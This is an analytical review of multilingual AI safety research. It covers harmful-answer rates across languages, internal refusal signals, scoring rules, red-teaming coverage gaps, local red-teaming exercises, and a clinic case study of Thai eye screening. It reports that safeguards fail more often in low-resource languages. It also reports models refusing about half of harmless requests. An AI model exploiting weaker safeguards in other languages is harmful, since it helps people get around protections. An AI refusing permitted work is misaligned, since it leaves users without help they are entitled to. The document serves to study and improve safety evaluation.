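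When the researchers held back all the data from one language and predicted it from the other nine, their predictive model ranked a safe case above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, where 50% is guessing. A developer who has tested nine languages can apparently use the results to identify which requests and models to worry about in an untested tenth. The method did less well at predicting a new company's models, where looking up how often other models had failed on the same request in the same language worked slightly better.

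The study used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and its authors checked it more thoroughly than most. The judge agreed with one human grader on 93% of 300 answers and with another on 97%. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with people averaged 0.96 in English and 0.73 in Bengali, though each language had only 30 answers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the measured failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

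### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports a much gloomier result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In small open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reports that less than 10% of the English refusal signal survives in most cases. This figure describes a signal inside the model, not the percentage of refusals that survive.

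As a language model reads a request, each of its layers converts the text into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful English requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. Earlier work had linked a difference of this kind to refusal. They then calculated the same difference for each African language and measured how much of the English one it contained:

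retained share = (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>other</sub>) / (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the English difference is (10, 0) and the Twi difference is (1, 7). The retained share is 10/100, or 10%, even though the Twi difference is about 70% as long as the English one, because it points in another direction. A low share therefore means that the model doesn't separate harmful from harmless Twi in the way it does in English, but it may still separate them in another way.

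For three of the models, the paper gives the share in each of the four languages. It was 27% for Llama in Swahili and below 10% in the other eleven cases, including six where it was negative.

To connect the internal signal with behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to produce a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. The average was about 1%, but this may understate how often the models refuse, because there are many other ways to do so. In the joint test, for instance, models tended to avoid a direct "no" in Farsi and Japanese. Hausa had the weakest internal signal of the four languages but the highest probability of a refusal phrase, at 3.6%, compared with about 0.2% for each of the others.

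Native speakers who read the models' answers found failures of both safeguards and language ability. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in fluent Swahili, so it clearly understood the request and had no working safeguard against it. In other answers, the models repeated themselves, switched languages or produced corrupted Amharic script, and a model that can't write Amharic is also unable to refuse requests in it. The researchers acknowledge that the way the models split Amharic words into fragments probably also distorts the internal measurements.

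An earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), seems to contradict them. It found that the internal refusal signal was much the same across languages. Its restriction to safety-aligned languages probably explains most of the conflict, since Oppong and colleagues note that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages. Together, the studies suggest that the signal carries over to languages that developers have worked on but largely not to others, as home-turf bias would predict. Even in the safety-trained languages, models often separated harmful requests from harmless ones less cleanly than in English.

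### Refusing and failing to understand

The Hmong problem from 2023 runs through all of this research, and *XL-SafetyBench* deals with it by measuring it. Choi and colleagues sort answers to harmful requests into three groups:

harmful + off-target + refused = 100%

An off-target answer is irrelevant or incoherent. Two models can each give harmful answers to 8% of harmful requests. The first might refuse the remaining 92%, while the second refuses 20% and gives off-target answers to 72%. The second model has hardly any safeguard, and it might well become more dangerous if its developer made it better at the language and changed nothing else.

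The test covers ten countries, with one language each. Language models drafted the requests and native speakers chose among them, so many concern local institutions, such as *jeonse*, South Korea's system of large housing deposits. The rates are so high because the team kept only prompts that had already succeeded against another model.

Ten leading models gave almost no off-target answers. On average, they gave harmful answers to 34.5% of the prompts for the United States and 45.9% of those for the other nine countries, with the highest rates for the United Arab Emirates (57.0%) and South Korea (52.8%). That fits home-turf bias, but the differences between models were far larger, with averages ranging from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. Mistral is a French company, but its model showed no home advantage because it gave harmful answers to nearly all prompts, including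 98.2% of the French ones and 96.7% of the Indonesian ones.

Among 27 models built for particular countries, however, those with fewer harmful answers tended to have more off-target ones (correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is automatic, because the shares of harmful answers, off-target answers and refusals must add up to 100%. But of the seven local models with harmful rates below 35%, four gave more off-target answers than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, had a harmful rate of only 8.0%, better than most of the leading models, but it also scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge. Building a model for a language evidently doesn't guarantee that it has safeguards in that language.

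*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found much the same in small models. Of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% were failures to produce a usable answer or objections to the language itself. In larger models, refusals made up between 70% and 91% of the non-harmful answers in every language tested, so this problem may matter less for the models most people use.

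*TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, recommends reporting harmful and off-target rates side by side, since either can mislead by itself. Languages with less text did worse when the two rates were added together, a pattern that the separate rates had obscured. Swahili had the most explicit refusals. The models also refused a large share of harmless requests, often near 50%, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. A model that refuses half of all harmless requests will score well on harmful ones but be of little use.

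### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in scoring. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful requests in Twi, of which 10 are harmful, 30 are refusals and 60 are garbled. Four of the scoring rules above would produce quite different results from these same answers.

| Scoring rule | What happens to garbled answers | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | They stay in the total but don't count as failures | 10% harmful |
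| Zhang and colleagues | The researchers drop them | 25% harmful |
| Joint test | They are irrelevant, so not acceptable | 30% acceptable |
| Choi and colleagues | They get their own rate | 10% harmful, 60% off-target |

Graders in the joint test could also mark an answer as "not applicable", so its actual figure might differ. The rule matters most where models perform poorly in a language. Zhang and colleagues dropped only 0.7% of answers, so it made little difference to their results. It made a large difference in the 2023 study, where most Hmong and Guarani answers were unclear.

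The choice of models matters at least as much, because results for small open-weight models don't carry over to commercial ones, or the reverse. Small open-weight models with no safety training in Twi will probably fail in Twi. The commercial models in the item response study, which come from companies with far more resources, failed on between 2.3% and 28.1% of requests overall.

Grok's conflicting results are the hardest to explain. It was least safe in English in the item response study, but in *XL-SafetyBench*, Grok 4.20 gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the American prompts and to between 21% and 48% of the prompts for every other country. The studies tested different versions of Grok, and xAI may have strengthened the English safeguards between them. The item response study also translated the same English requests into every language, while *XL-SafetyBench* used separate requests written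 for each country, so its American prompts may just have been easier for Grok to recognise as harmful.

Requests written in English might also lose some of their force in translation, which would make safeguards in English look weaker than they are. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared in their second collection of requests. But its creators had also translated from English, so that result can't rule out the explanation. Running one version of Grok on both sets of requests would do more to settle the question than another survey of many models.

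Adapting requests to local culture is another possible explanation, but the African study gives it little support. Native speakers rewrote each literal translation in more natural local terms, and the average chance of a standard refusal phrase rose only from 1.05% to 1.15%. However, they kept the underlying harm the same. *XL-SafetyBench* changes both the harm and the wording, but it covers only one country per language, so it can't separate the effect of Arabic, for example, from the effect of requests about the Emirates.

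### One rate for seven languages

Developers publish some multilingual results in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports tests with harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Across all seven languages, 94.67% of the answers were harmless when the model had no added instructions, and 99.53% were harmless with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat app. The model refused 0% of harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34% in the second. Anthropic counted an answer as a failure if it refused a request and then gave related practical detail. Such refusals resemble the warnings that misled the judge in the joint test.

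The card gives one failure rate for all seven languages together. The lower that rate is, the less room there is for a high rate in any one language. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, the 5.33% failure rate without added instructions could mean 5.33% in every language, or about 2% in six and 25% in the seventh. In the chat app, only 0.47% of answers failed, so with the same equal split, the rate in one language could be no more than about 3.3%, even if every failure were in that language. The pooled figure is therefore fairly strong evidence that failures are uncommon for people who use the app in Hindi or Korean.

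It is no such evidence for speakers of Swahili, Telugu or Hausa, because the test included no low-resource language.

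## Red-teaming: who decides which harms to look for

A developer could translate its safety tests into every language its users speak and still miss some harms, because a translated test covers the same harms as the original. If the English list of harms omits caste-based insults, the Hindi version will too.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this problem the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the people a harm list's writers had in mind and the people who use the system. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, was responding to studies in which automated red-teaming found more weaknesses than human red-teaming, faster and at lower cost. Some readers had concluded that developers could soon do without human red-teamers.

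### How a harm goes missing

Gaikwad starts from the claim that a harm list reflects whoever wrote it. At present that mostly means English speakers who have American and British law and Western institutions in mind. One person's interests can also shape a test. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 117 of the 4,326 factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA ask when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced them to a single contributor. A count of questions by country would therefore make Colombia look very well covered. SimpleQA isn't a safety test, but one contributor could easily skew a safety test in the same way.

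A test built from a list of harms rarely turns up harms that the list leaves out. Automation doesn't change this, according to Gaikwad. Automated attackers reword prompts and search the known categories more thoroughly, but they don't identify missing categories. Noticing a gap like this usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.

Suppose a model has 100 serious weaknesses, 80 involving harms on the list and 20 involving harms that nobody listed. A human team finds 40 of the 80, and an automated attacker finds 76. If the developer fixes every weakness found, 60 remain after the human test and 24 after the automated one, so automation has made the model much safer. But the developer may now believe that about four weaknesses are left, and running the attacker for another month can remove at most those four.

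A harm missing from the list could still be added after release if users experience it and someone reports it. Gaikwad accepts that such reports do good. However, databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm that only Yoruba speakers discuss may never be recorded, in which case faster patching won't help.

### Bank fraud, drug trials and pulse oximeters

Gaikwad argues that other fields have made the same mistake. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by the security of its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves had exploited faulty software and hardware, banks' mistakes in setting up their systems, and the procedures people followed. Almost none of the fraud involved breaking the mathematics. Later researchers found other attacks the proofs didn't cover, such as recovering a secret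 key from the time a computation takes or the current it draws.

The other precedents are medical. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early-phase drug trials, at first to protect them, so most data on doses and side effects came from men. Manufacturers of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

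The medical cases are good examples of home-turf bias, but the testers were already looking for the relevant harms, side effects and wrong oxygen readings. The same tests on more women and more dark-skinned patients would have found the problem. Only the bank case clearly involves a kind of failure that the experts weren't looking for. This difference matters because translating a test can at least partly fix the underrepresentation of some groups, but it doesn't add harms that the original test left out.

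Gaikwad also says that the correction always came from outside the original community, which is too strong. The FDA reversed its own rule. The papers that introduced timing attacks and attacks that provoke hardware errors appeared at cryptographers' own main conferences. Researchers had documented the effect of skin colour on pulse oximeter readings by 2005, and no fix followed, so by then the obstacle was no longer ignorance. Anderson made his discovery by studying real frauds, which suggests that good enough incident records can correct a list of harms.

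### Seventy-five requests in six languages

To check whether the gap persists, Gaikwad tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A translation program produced versions in five other languages, and a second small Meta model, Llama Guard 3, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left out the 25 copyright requests because they measured ability more than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

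| Language | Unsafe, plain requests (of 50) | Unsafe, requests with context (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five languages together had 35 unsafe answers in 375, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 770 experiments. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they all come from the same 75 requests. As few as ten requests could account for all 35 unsafe answers. English's zero unsafe answers in 75 are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

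No Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba labels, and a larger version of Llama Guard 3 did badly on African languages in another test, so some of the labels are probably wrong. Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% that researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023 and infers that the gap has shrunk. But the 79% combined the results from four languages, and the two experiments used different models and requests.

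The more basic limit is that the experiment translates an existing harm list, so it couldn't have revealed harms missing from it. At most it shows that listed harms get through more often in other languages, and the much larger studies of translated requests are better evidence of that. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and doesn't claim to separate translation errors from other causes. Its main attraction is that anyone with a good laptop can repeat it in about two hours.

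### What local testers found

A direct test of the argument would be to have people from elsewhere write the list. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did something close to this in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI testing. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 350 participants from nine Asian countries. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) lists it as one of three of the largest public exercises in which outsiders red-teamed released models.

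Before the attacks began in the exercise described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, experts from each country started with a common bias benchmark and named the three kinds of bias that concerned them most. Of their 27 choices, 25 fitted under nine shared headings, such as gender, religion and geography. The other two were caste, chosen by India's experts, and physical appearance, chosen by South Korea's.

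Local experts added a little to the list, but they mostly contributed local content for existing headings. Participants got biased answers by asking which city in China is the richest, or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Any list with a "geography" heading covers both questions in principle, but a tester in California would be unlikely to think of the second. Whether a harm is "missing" therefore depends on how broad the headings are, and a list can look complete when nobody has written the test cases needed in a place like Busan.

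Participants collected 1,335 biased answers in the half-day event, 86.1% of them with a single prompt, although they were told to act like ordinary users. Of the successful prompts, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. That split is weak evidence that safeguards were worse in the regional languages, because it isn't a failure rate. If 70% of all attempts were in regional languages, the models did about equally well in both. IMDA says that the testers' language skills influenced the result. The models, which included Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, are also old now. IMDA repeated the exercise in 2026 with over 80 people from 14 countries, but tested for data leaks in AI apps instead (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

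Local harm lists can differ more than Singapore's did. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven categories that two widely used harm lists lack. The seven include supernatural beliefs, regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, Indonesia's official state philosophy. Many people would consider some of these political opinions. A government could use such a list to make models refuse legitimate criticism, so having another country decide which harms to look for still leaves open who in that country should decide.

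Mustafa and Wu also report ChatGPT's results on three Chinese benchmarks. It gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, which includes questions about values such as harmony and benevolence, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on the other two. Translation can't explain the difference, since all three tests are in Chinese. But the FLAMES prompts are also more adversarial, so the local values may account for only part of it.

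### 155 experts and a lot of machine writing

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a test from the concerns of 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. The experts had written 8,091 queries for a Google project, and the team used a subset of the English ones. One query concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that being young protects them from the health risks.

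The experts chose the concerns, and machines wrote nearly everything else. GPT-5 turned each query into five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models wrote one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages. Four native speakers checked 20 examples each. An automatic filter then removed poor translations, which cut the Igbo test set from 388 conversations to 98.

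The test is for guard models, which check another model's answers, and for general language models doing the same job. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many violations a model catches with how often its alarms are right. A perfect score is 100. (If half the conversations break a rule, a guard that flagged every one of them would score 67.)

| Model | Designed to apply | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
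|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | A fixed harm list | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | A fixed harm list | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | A fixed harm list | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | A fixed harm list | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | Rules in the prompt | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | Any instructions | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Abdullahi and colleagues emphasise the fall from left to right, which affects nearly every model, though not PolyGuard. The content is the same in every column, so the fall reflects the change of language, though some of it may come from the machine translation. Gaikwad argues that machine-translated prompts understate the problem and cites the fall as a reason to treat the 9.3% as a lower bound, but the conversations in Abdullahi and colleagues' test are machine-translated too.

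The English results are more informative about harm lists. All seven general models in the study scored between 94 and 99 in English, so African experts' concerns weren't hard for a model to handle once someone had written them as English rules. The guards designed around a fixed list did much worse on the same English conversations. A coverage gap would produce this pattern, which is probably the best evidence for one in any of these studies.

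The result isn't conclusive, because the fixed-list guards were never meant to enforce such specific rules. An assistant can break a rule about recommending local clinics without doing anything that a general harm list should prohibit. The obvious control would be a second set of rules, written in the same way from the queries of 155 American experts. If the guards did just as badly on those, the cause would be the rules' specificity rather than their African origin.

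### What a tester's background changes

Gaikwad cites a Google DeepMind study as evidence that people catch the failures their background prepares them for. In that study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people red-teamed a language model in 8,360 English conversations. The researchers instructed some of them to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, defined by gender, race or both. They then compared annotators who belonged to that group with those who did not.

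Members of the group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders were more likely to excuse an answer because it contained a refusal or disclaimer. The LLM judge in the multilingual joint test also tended to do this.

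A higher rate of objections doesn't prove that group members are better judges, though they presumably know more about the insults people use against them. Annotators' beliefs also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

People attacking a model about their own group succeeded about as often as outsiders did, with no significant difference. But Weidinger and colleagues had told every attacker which rule to break and, for these two rules, which group to target, so the study couldn't test whether background affects which harms people think to look for. Gaikwad's argument depends on that claim. The study does support a different claim, that background affects what people count as a failure.

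### The case for automated red-teaming

People who choose their own attacks can also search too narrowly. Weidinger and colleagues sorted nearly 15,000 conversations by topic, including some that users of a real system had flagged because it behaved badly. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations. In two earlier exercises with open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference, the share was about 0.5%. Anthropic's testers had concentrated on crime and other malicious uses, and many at DEF CON had tried to extract passwords and personal data. Users also flag answers that are merely useless, so not all of this mismatch concerns safety. A program that works systematically through a list at least does not favor the more exciting items.

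Automated tests are also much easier to repeat. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to check that old weaknesses had not come back, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Bringing together 54 experts from nine countries for every new version of a model would be far too slow. IMDA calls human red-teaming "very resource-intensive", and it is exploring ways to automate the work and is turning the results of its challenge into benchmarks. Gaikwad recommends roughly this division of labour, in which people extend the list and programs search it.

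Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker that is confined to an English-centred harm list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as testers from those settings do.
- The harms that English tests miss turn out to be scattered at random across languages and countries.
- Incident reports show no skew by language or access, and pick up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English.

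The comparison between automated attackers and local testers matters most, and Gaikwad didn't run it. Gaikwad's prediction is also almost sure to hold as worded, because a program confined to a list will have trouble finding things outside it. But developers could ask a language model which harms matter in Chennai and are missing from the list. Caste would almost certainly come up, because so much has been written about it in English. Language models have already drafted requests about South Korean housing deposits for *XL-SafetyBench*, though native speakers chose which ones to keep. Harms that people rarely write about online would be much harder to find this way.

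The small experiment favours Gaikwad's view of the pattern of missed harms, but in a far larger study xAI's Grok was least safe in English. Both studies tested only for harms on a list. The claim about incident reports looks solid as long as the databases depend on English-language news.

A list might also work better in other countries if its entries were actions instead of words or topics. Sabadin and colleagues point out that asking a child to keep a conversation secret, demanding money and cutting someone off from their friends are recognisable in any culture. If so, a well-written list from one country might cover a lot of harm in another. They present this as a hypothesis, and the test sets needed to check it don't exist yet. The approach also seems less promising for bias, where the offence often depends on local history.

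### Who does the testing now

Few red-teaming reports say who the testers were. According to Weidinger and colleagues, in the earlier studies that did, most testers were white, heterosexual and not disabled, and men often outnumbered women.

Research on safety has a similar slant. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and classified the ones that were about safety by the language they studied. Researchers had studied English about ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Half of the English-only papers didn't name their language, whereas every paper on another language did. Multilingual and non-English papers increased over the period, but English-only papers increased faster.

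Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that speakers of the tested languages had written all the material for only eight. Most of the rest mixed local writing with translated or machine-written text. The reviewers scored the 27 safety benchmarks from 0 to 2 on local harm categories, where 0 meant applying a Western list everywhere and 2 meant deriving the categories locally. The average was 0.81. Such scores involve a lot of judgement, but two reviewers agreed fairly well on this one. Local authorship doesn't guarantee breadth, as about two-thirds of the contributors to an Arabic benchmark came from Egypt.

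Some benchmarks drop a harm because its meaning changes between countries. SafetyBench, which covers Chinese and English, excludes the whole category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions systematically diverged. The remaining categories are easier to score, but users of either language can still ask about politics.

The survey also looked at developers' own reports in May 2025. Of 24 top-ranked models with a system report, 20 supported many languages, and developers of only five reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Developers have since released several generations of models, so the figure may well be out of date.

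More recently, Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. External testers may well share the language, city and assumptions of the developer's staff, so knowing that they took part reveals little about which harms the testing covered. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the company also tested the model on difficult requests from real use. This is a promising way to find harms missing from a developer's own list, because the requests come from users. How well it works depends on how the company selects the requests, since a filter that recognises only known harms would miss new ones.

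Independent audits can find harms in systems already in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They are auditors and would benefit from more demand, but the number is still low. An unpublished audit of a system that scored 3.9 million Latin American children for their risk of mistreatment found that, in practice, the system detected poverty. A test of how accurately the system predicted its own target could have missed this.

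### Kenya's part in the joint tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish taking part in a test from having authority over it. They divide that authority into control over the design, such as which harms to test for and how to score the results, and control over the infrastructure, such as the computers and access to the models. They reviewed the public records of twelve African evaluation projects and of three joint tests by the international network of government institutes, whose only African member is Kenya.

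In the multilingual joint test, the institutes discussed the harm categories together. Singapore then wrote the guide for annotators, ran the models in all ten languages and led the analysis. Kenya graded the Swahili answers and wrote the Swahili analysis. A grader in that position can report that a model gives dangerous instructions after a disclaimer, as the Kenyan team did, but cannot find out how the model handles a scam that isn't in the prompts.

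Kenya's role grew in a July 2025 test of AI agents. This time its researchers added local risks by writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But according to the reports, a lead institute ran those tasks, and it also supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The Kenyan researchers were best placed to notice mistakes in Swahili but had little control over the tool that made them, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the mistakes.

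Lack of money doesn't fully explain the arrangement, because there is no record of Canada running models in any of the three tests either. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to specialise in language work. The records don't show whether the institutes chose their roles, and official reports may omit some of the smaller participants' work.

The African projects show a similar division. Teams that designed their own tests but ran them with free credits from AI companies could publish what they liked, but couldn't be sure they could repeat the work. Only two of the twelve projects controlled both the design and the resources. One was a Ugandan speech recognition project with a foundation grant, and the other was a South African study of sentiment in African languages that ran partly on its university's own hardware. Adan and colleagues count the ability to rerun a test as part of independence,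 so resources and independence are partly linked by definition. A lack of expensive computers isn't always the obstacle. In a study of fetal ultrasound, hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and a team in Barcelona analyzed them on one consumer graphics card.

Developers replace their models every few months, so being able to rerun the tests on a harm list matters almost as much as being able to write them. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Unless that changes, it will probably need another institute to agree to run its fraud and phishing tasks on next year's models.

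## Clinic workflows: eye screening in Thailand and a clinician's assistant in Nairobi

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease did very well on photographs of Thai patients taken with Thai clinics' own cameras. Nurses who used it in Thai clinics still had serious problems, most of them unrelated to wrong diagnoses. The system stayed fairly accurate, unlike some medical models that lose accuracy at new hospitals, but it didn't fit the way the clinics worked.

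### Strong results on stored photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but early treatment often prevents that. To screen for it, a nurse or technician photographs the retina and someone grades how advanced the disease looks in the picture. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Its health ministry aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes but was reaching fewer than half.

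Google trained its system on more than 130,000 images, some from Indian hospitals, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The paper also lists the results of a 2016 test on 9,963 American photographs. At one threshold, the system flagged 97.5% of diseased cases (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of healthy ones (its specificity).

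The system then did just as well on Thai photographs. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested it on stored images of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 96%, compared with 73% and 98% for the local graders who did this work for the national programme. Because specialists had checked mainly the images on which the system and the local grader disagreed, these figures overstate the accuracy of both. Correcting for this lowers the sensitivities to 86% for the system and 61% for the graders.

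These figures exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because the local grader, the system or both rated them too poor to grade. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that excluding them may have inflated the system's results.

### Eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), by Beede, Baylor and colleagues, examines how nurses used an eye-screening system in 11 Thai clinics. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, a Google researcher, describes eight months of regular visits to the clinics. The team watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about their work.

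Before the clinics had the system, nurses sent every photograph to an ophthalmologist, usually in another town, who decided whether the patient needed an examination. Beede and colleagues report that nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically got results one to two weeks later. If a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and got an answer within days. The new system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still there.

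In practice, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes retook or edited rejected images, and they were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in them.

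The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Some nurses did benefit from the tool. One had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with it. Others hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

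### How a sensible filter caused needless trips

A blur or a dark patch in a photograph can hide a damaged vessel, and a patient wrongly told that their eyes are healthy could lose their sight. Google therefore had the system estimate whether each photograph was gradable and set a strict threshold to keep its grades accurate. This quality filter makes sense in the laboratory, where researchers working with stored images can drop a bad one.

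When a photograph is unreadable, the nurse can take another while the patient is still at the camera, but the lighting is the same and other people are waiting. If the next attempt also fails, the patient leaves without a result. The original study rules then required a referral, so patients with unreadable photographs got the same instruction as patients with signs of disease. Under the old routine, an ophthalmologist would have looked at the photograph first.

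Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people and 12% have disease serious enough to refer, about the same share as in the stored Thai images. The system has 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity on the people it grades, and the clinic refers everyone it doesn't grade.

| Share rejected | Referred because of a grade | Referred without a grade | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 152 | 0 | 152 |
| 5% | 144 | 50 | 194 |
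| 21% | 120 | 210 | 330 |

A test that leaves out rejected images gives the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows. But the bottom row has more than twice as many referrals as the top row, and nearly two-thirds of them come from the filter. These patients would take up specialists' time, and a shortage of specialists was a main reason for using the system.

The filter's threshold may have been reasonable, and the mistake may have been the automatic referral. In the 2019 study, when the system and the local grader disagreed about whether an image was gradable, specialists agreed with the system 71% of the time. Some eyes are also hard to photograph because of a problem that a specialist should examine, such as a cloudy lens.

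The researchers set aside 15% of the stored images, and when they planned the size of the 2019 study, they allowed for 20% of images being ungradable. That is close to what happened in the clinics, so the rejection rate should not have been a great surprise. But stored photographs couldn't show how long an upload would take at a rural clinic, whether a nurse would have time for a second attempt, or how far a patient would have to travel. The main error was to count a rejected image as neither right nor wrong instead of as a failure, much as some language-model studies drop garbled answers from their scores.

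This is an unusual kind of home-turf bias, because the setting was unfamiliar more because it was a working clinic than because it was in Thailand. The developer's own employees discovered the problem, and they looked for it before the system was in wide use.

### What Google fixed, and what remained

The team changed the referral rule during the study. According to Beede, eye specialists began reviewing ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records to decide whether the patient needed to travel. This spares patients needless trips but still takes some of the specialists' time.

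*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then reported the system's accuracy in live use. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the researchers screened patients at nine Thai primary care sites and analysed results for 7,651. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retinal specialists who read the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and nearly the same specificity.

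The system's sensitivity had been 97% in the 2019 test, but that test used a broader definition of disease, so the two figures can't be compared to measure how much accuracy it lost in live use. It still found more of the dangerous cases than the specialists did. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, but that total doesn't separate necessary trips from unnecessary ones.

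Accuracy was thus largely a solved problem. But Yuan and Lee (2022) wrote in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the study, that slow internet, missing electronic records and trouble with cameras still had no validated solutions. They also pointed out that retinal specialists had checked every image in the study, whereas the national programme relies on graders with less training. Faster diagnosis also does little for patients who can't get treatment afterwards.

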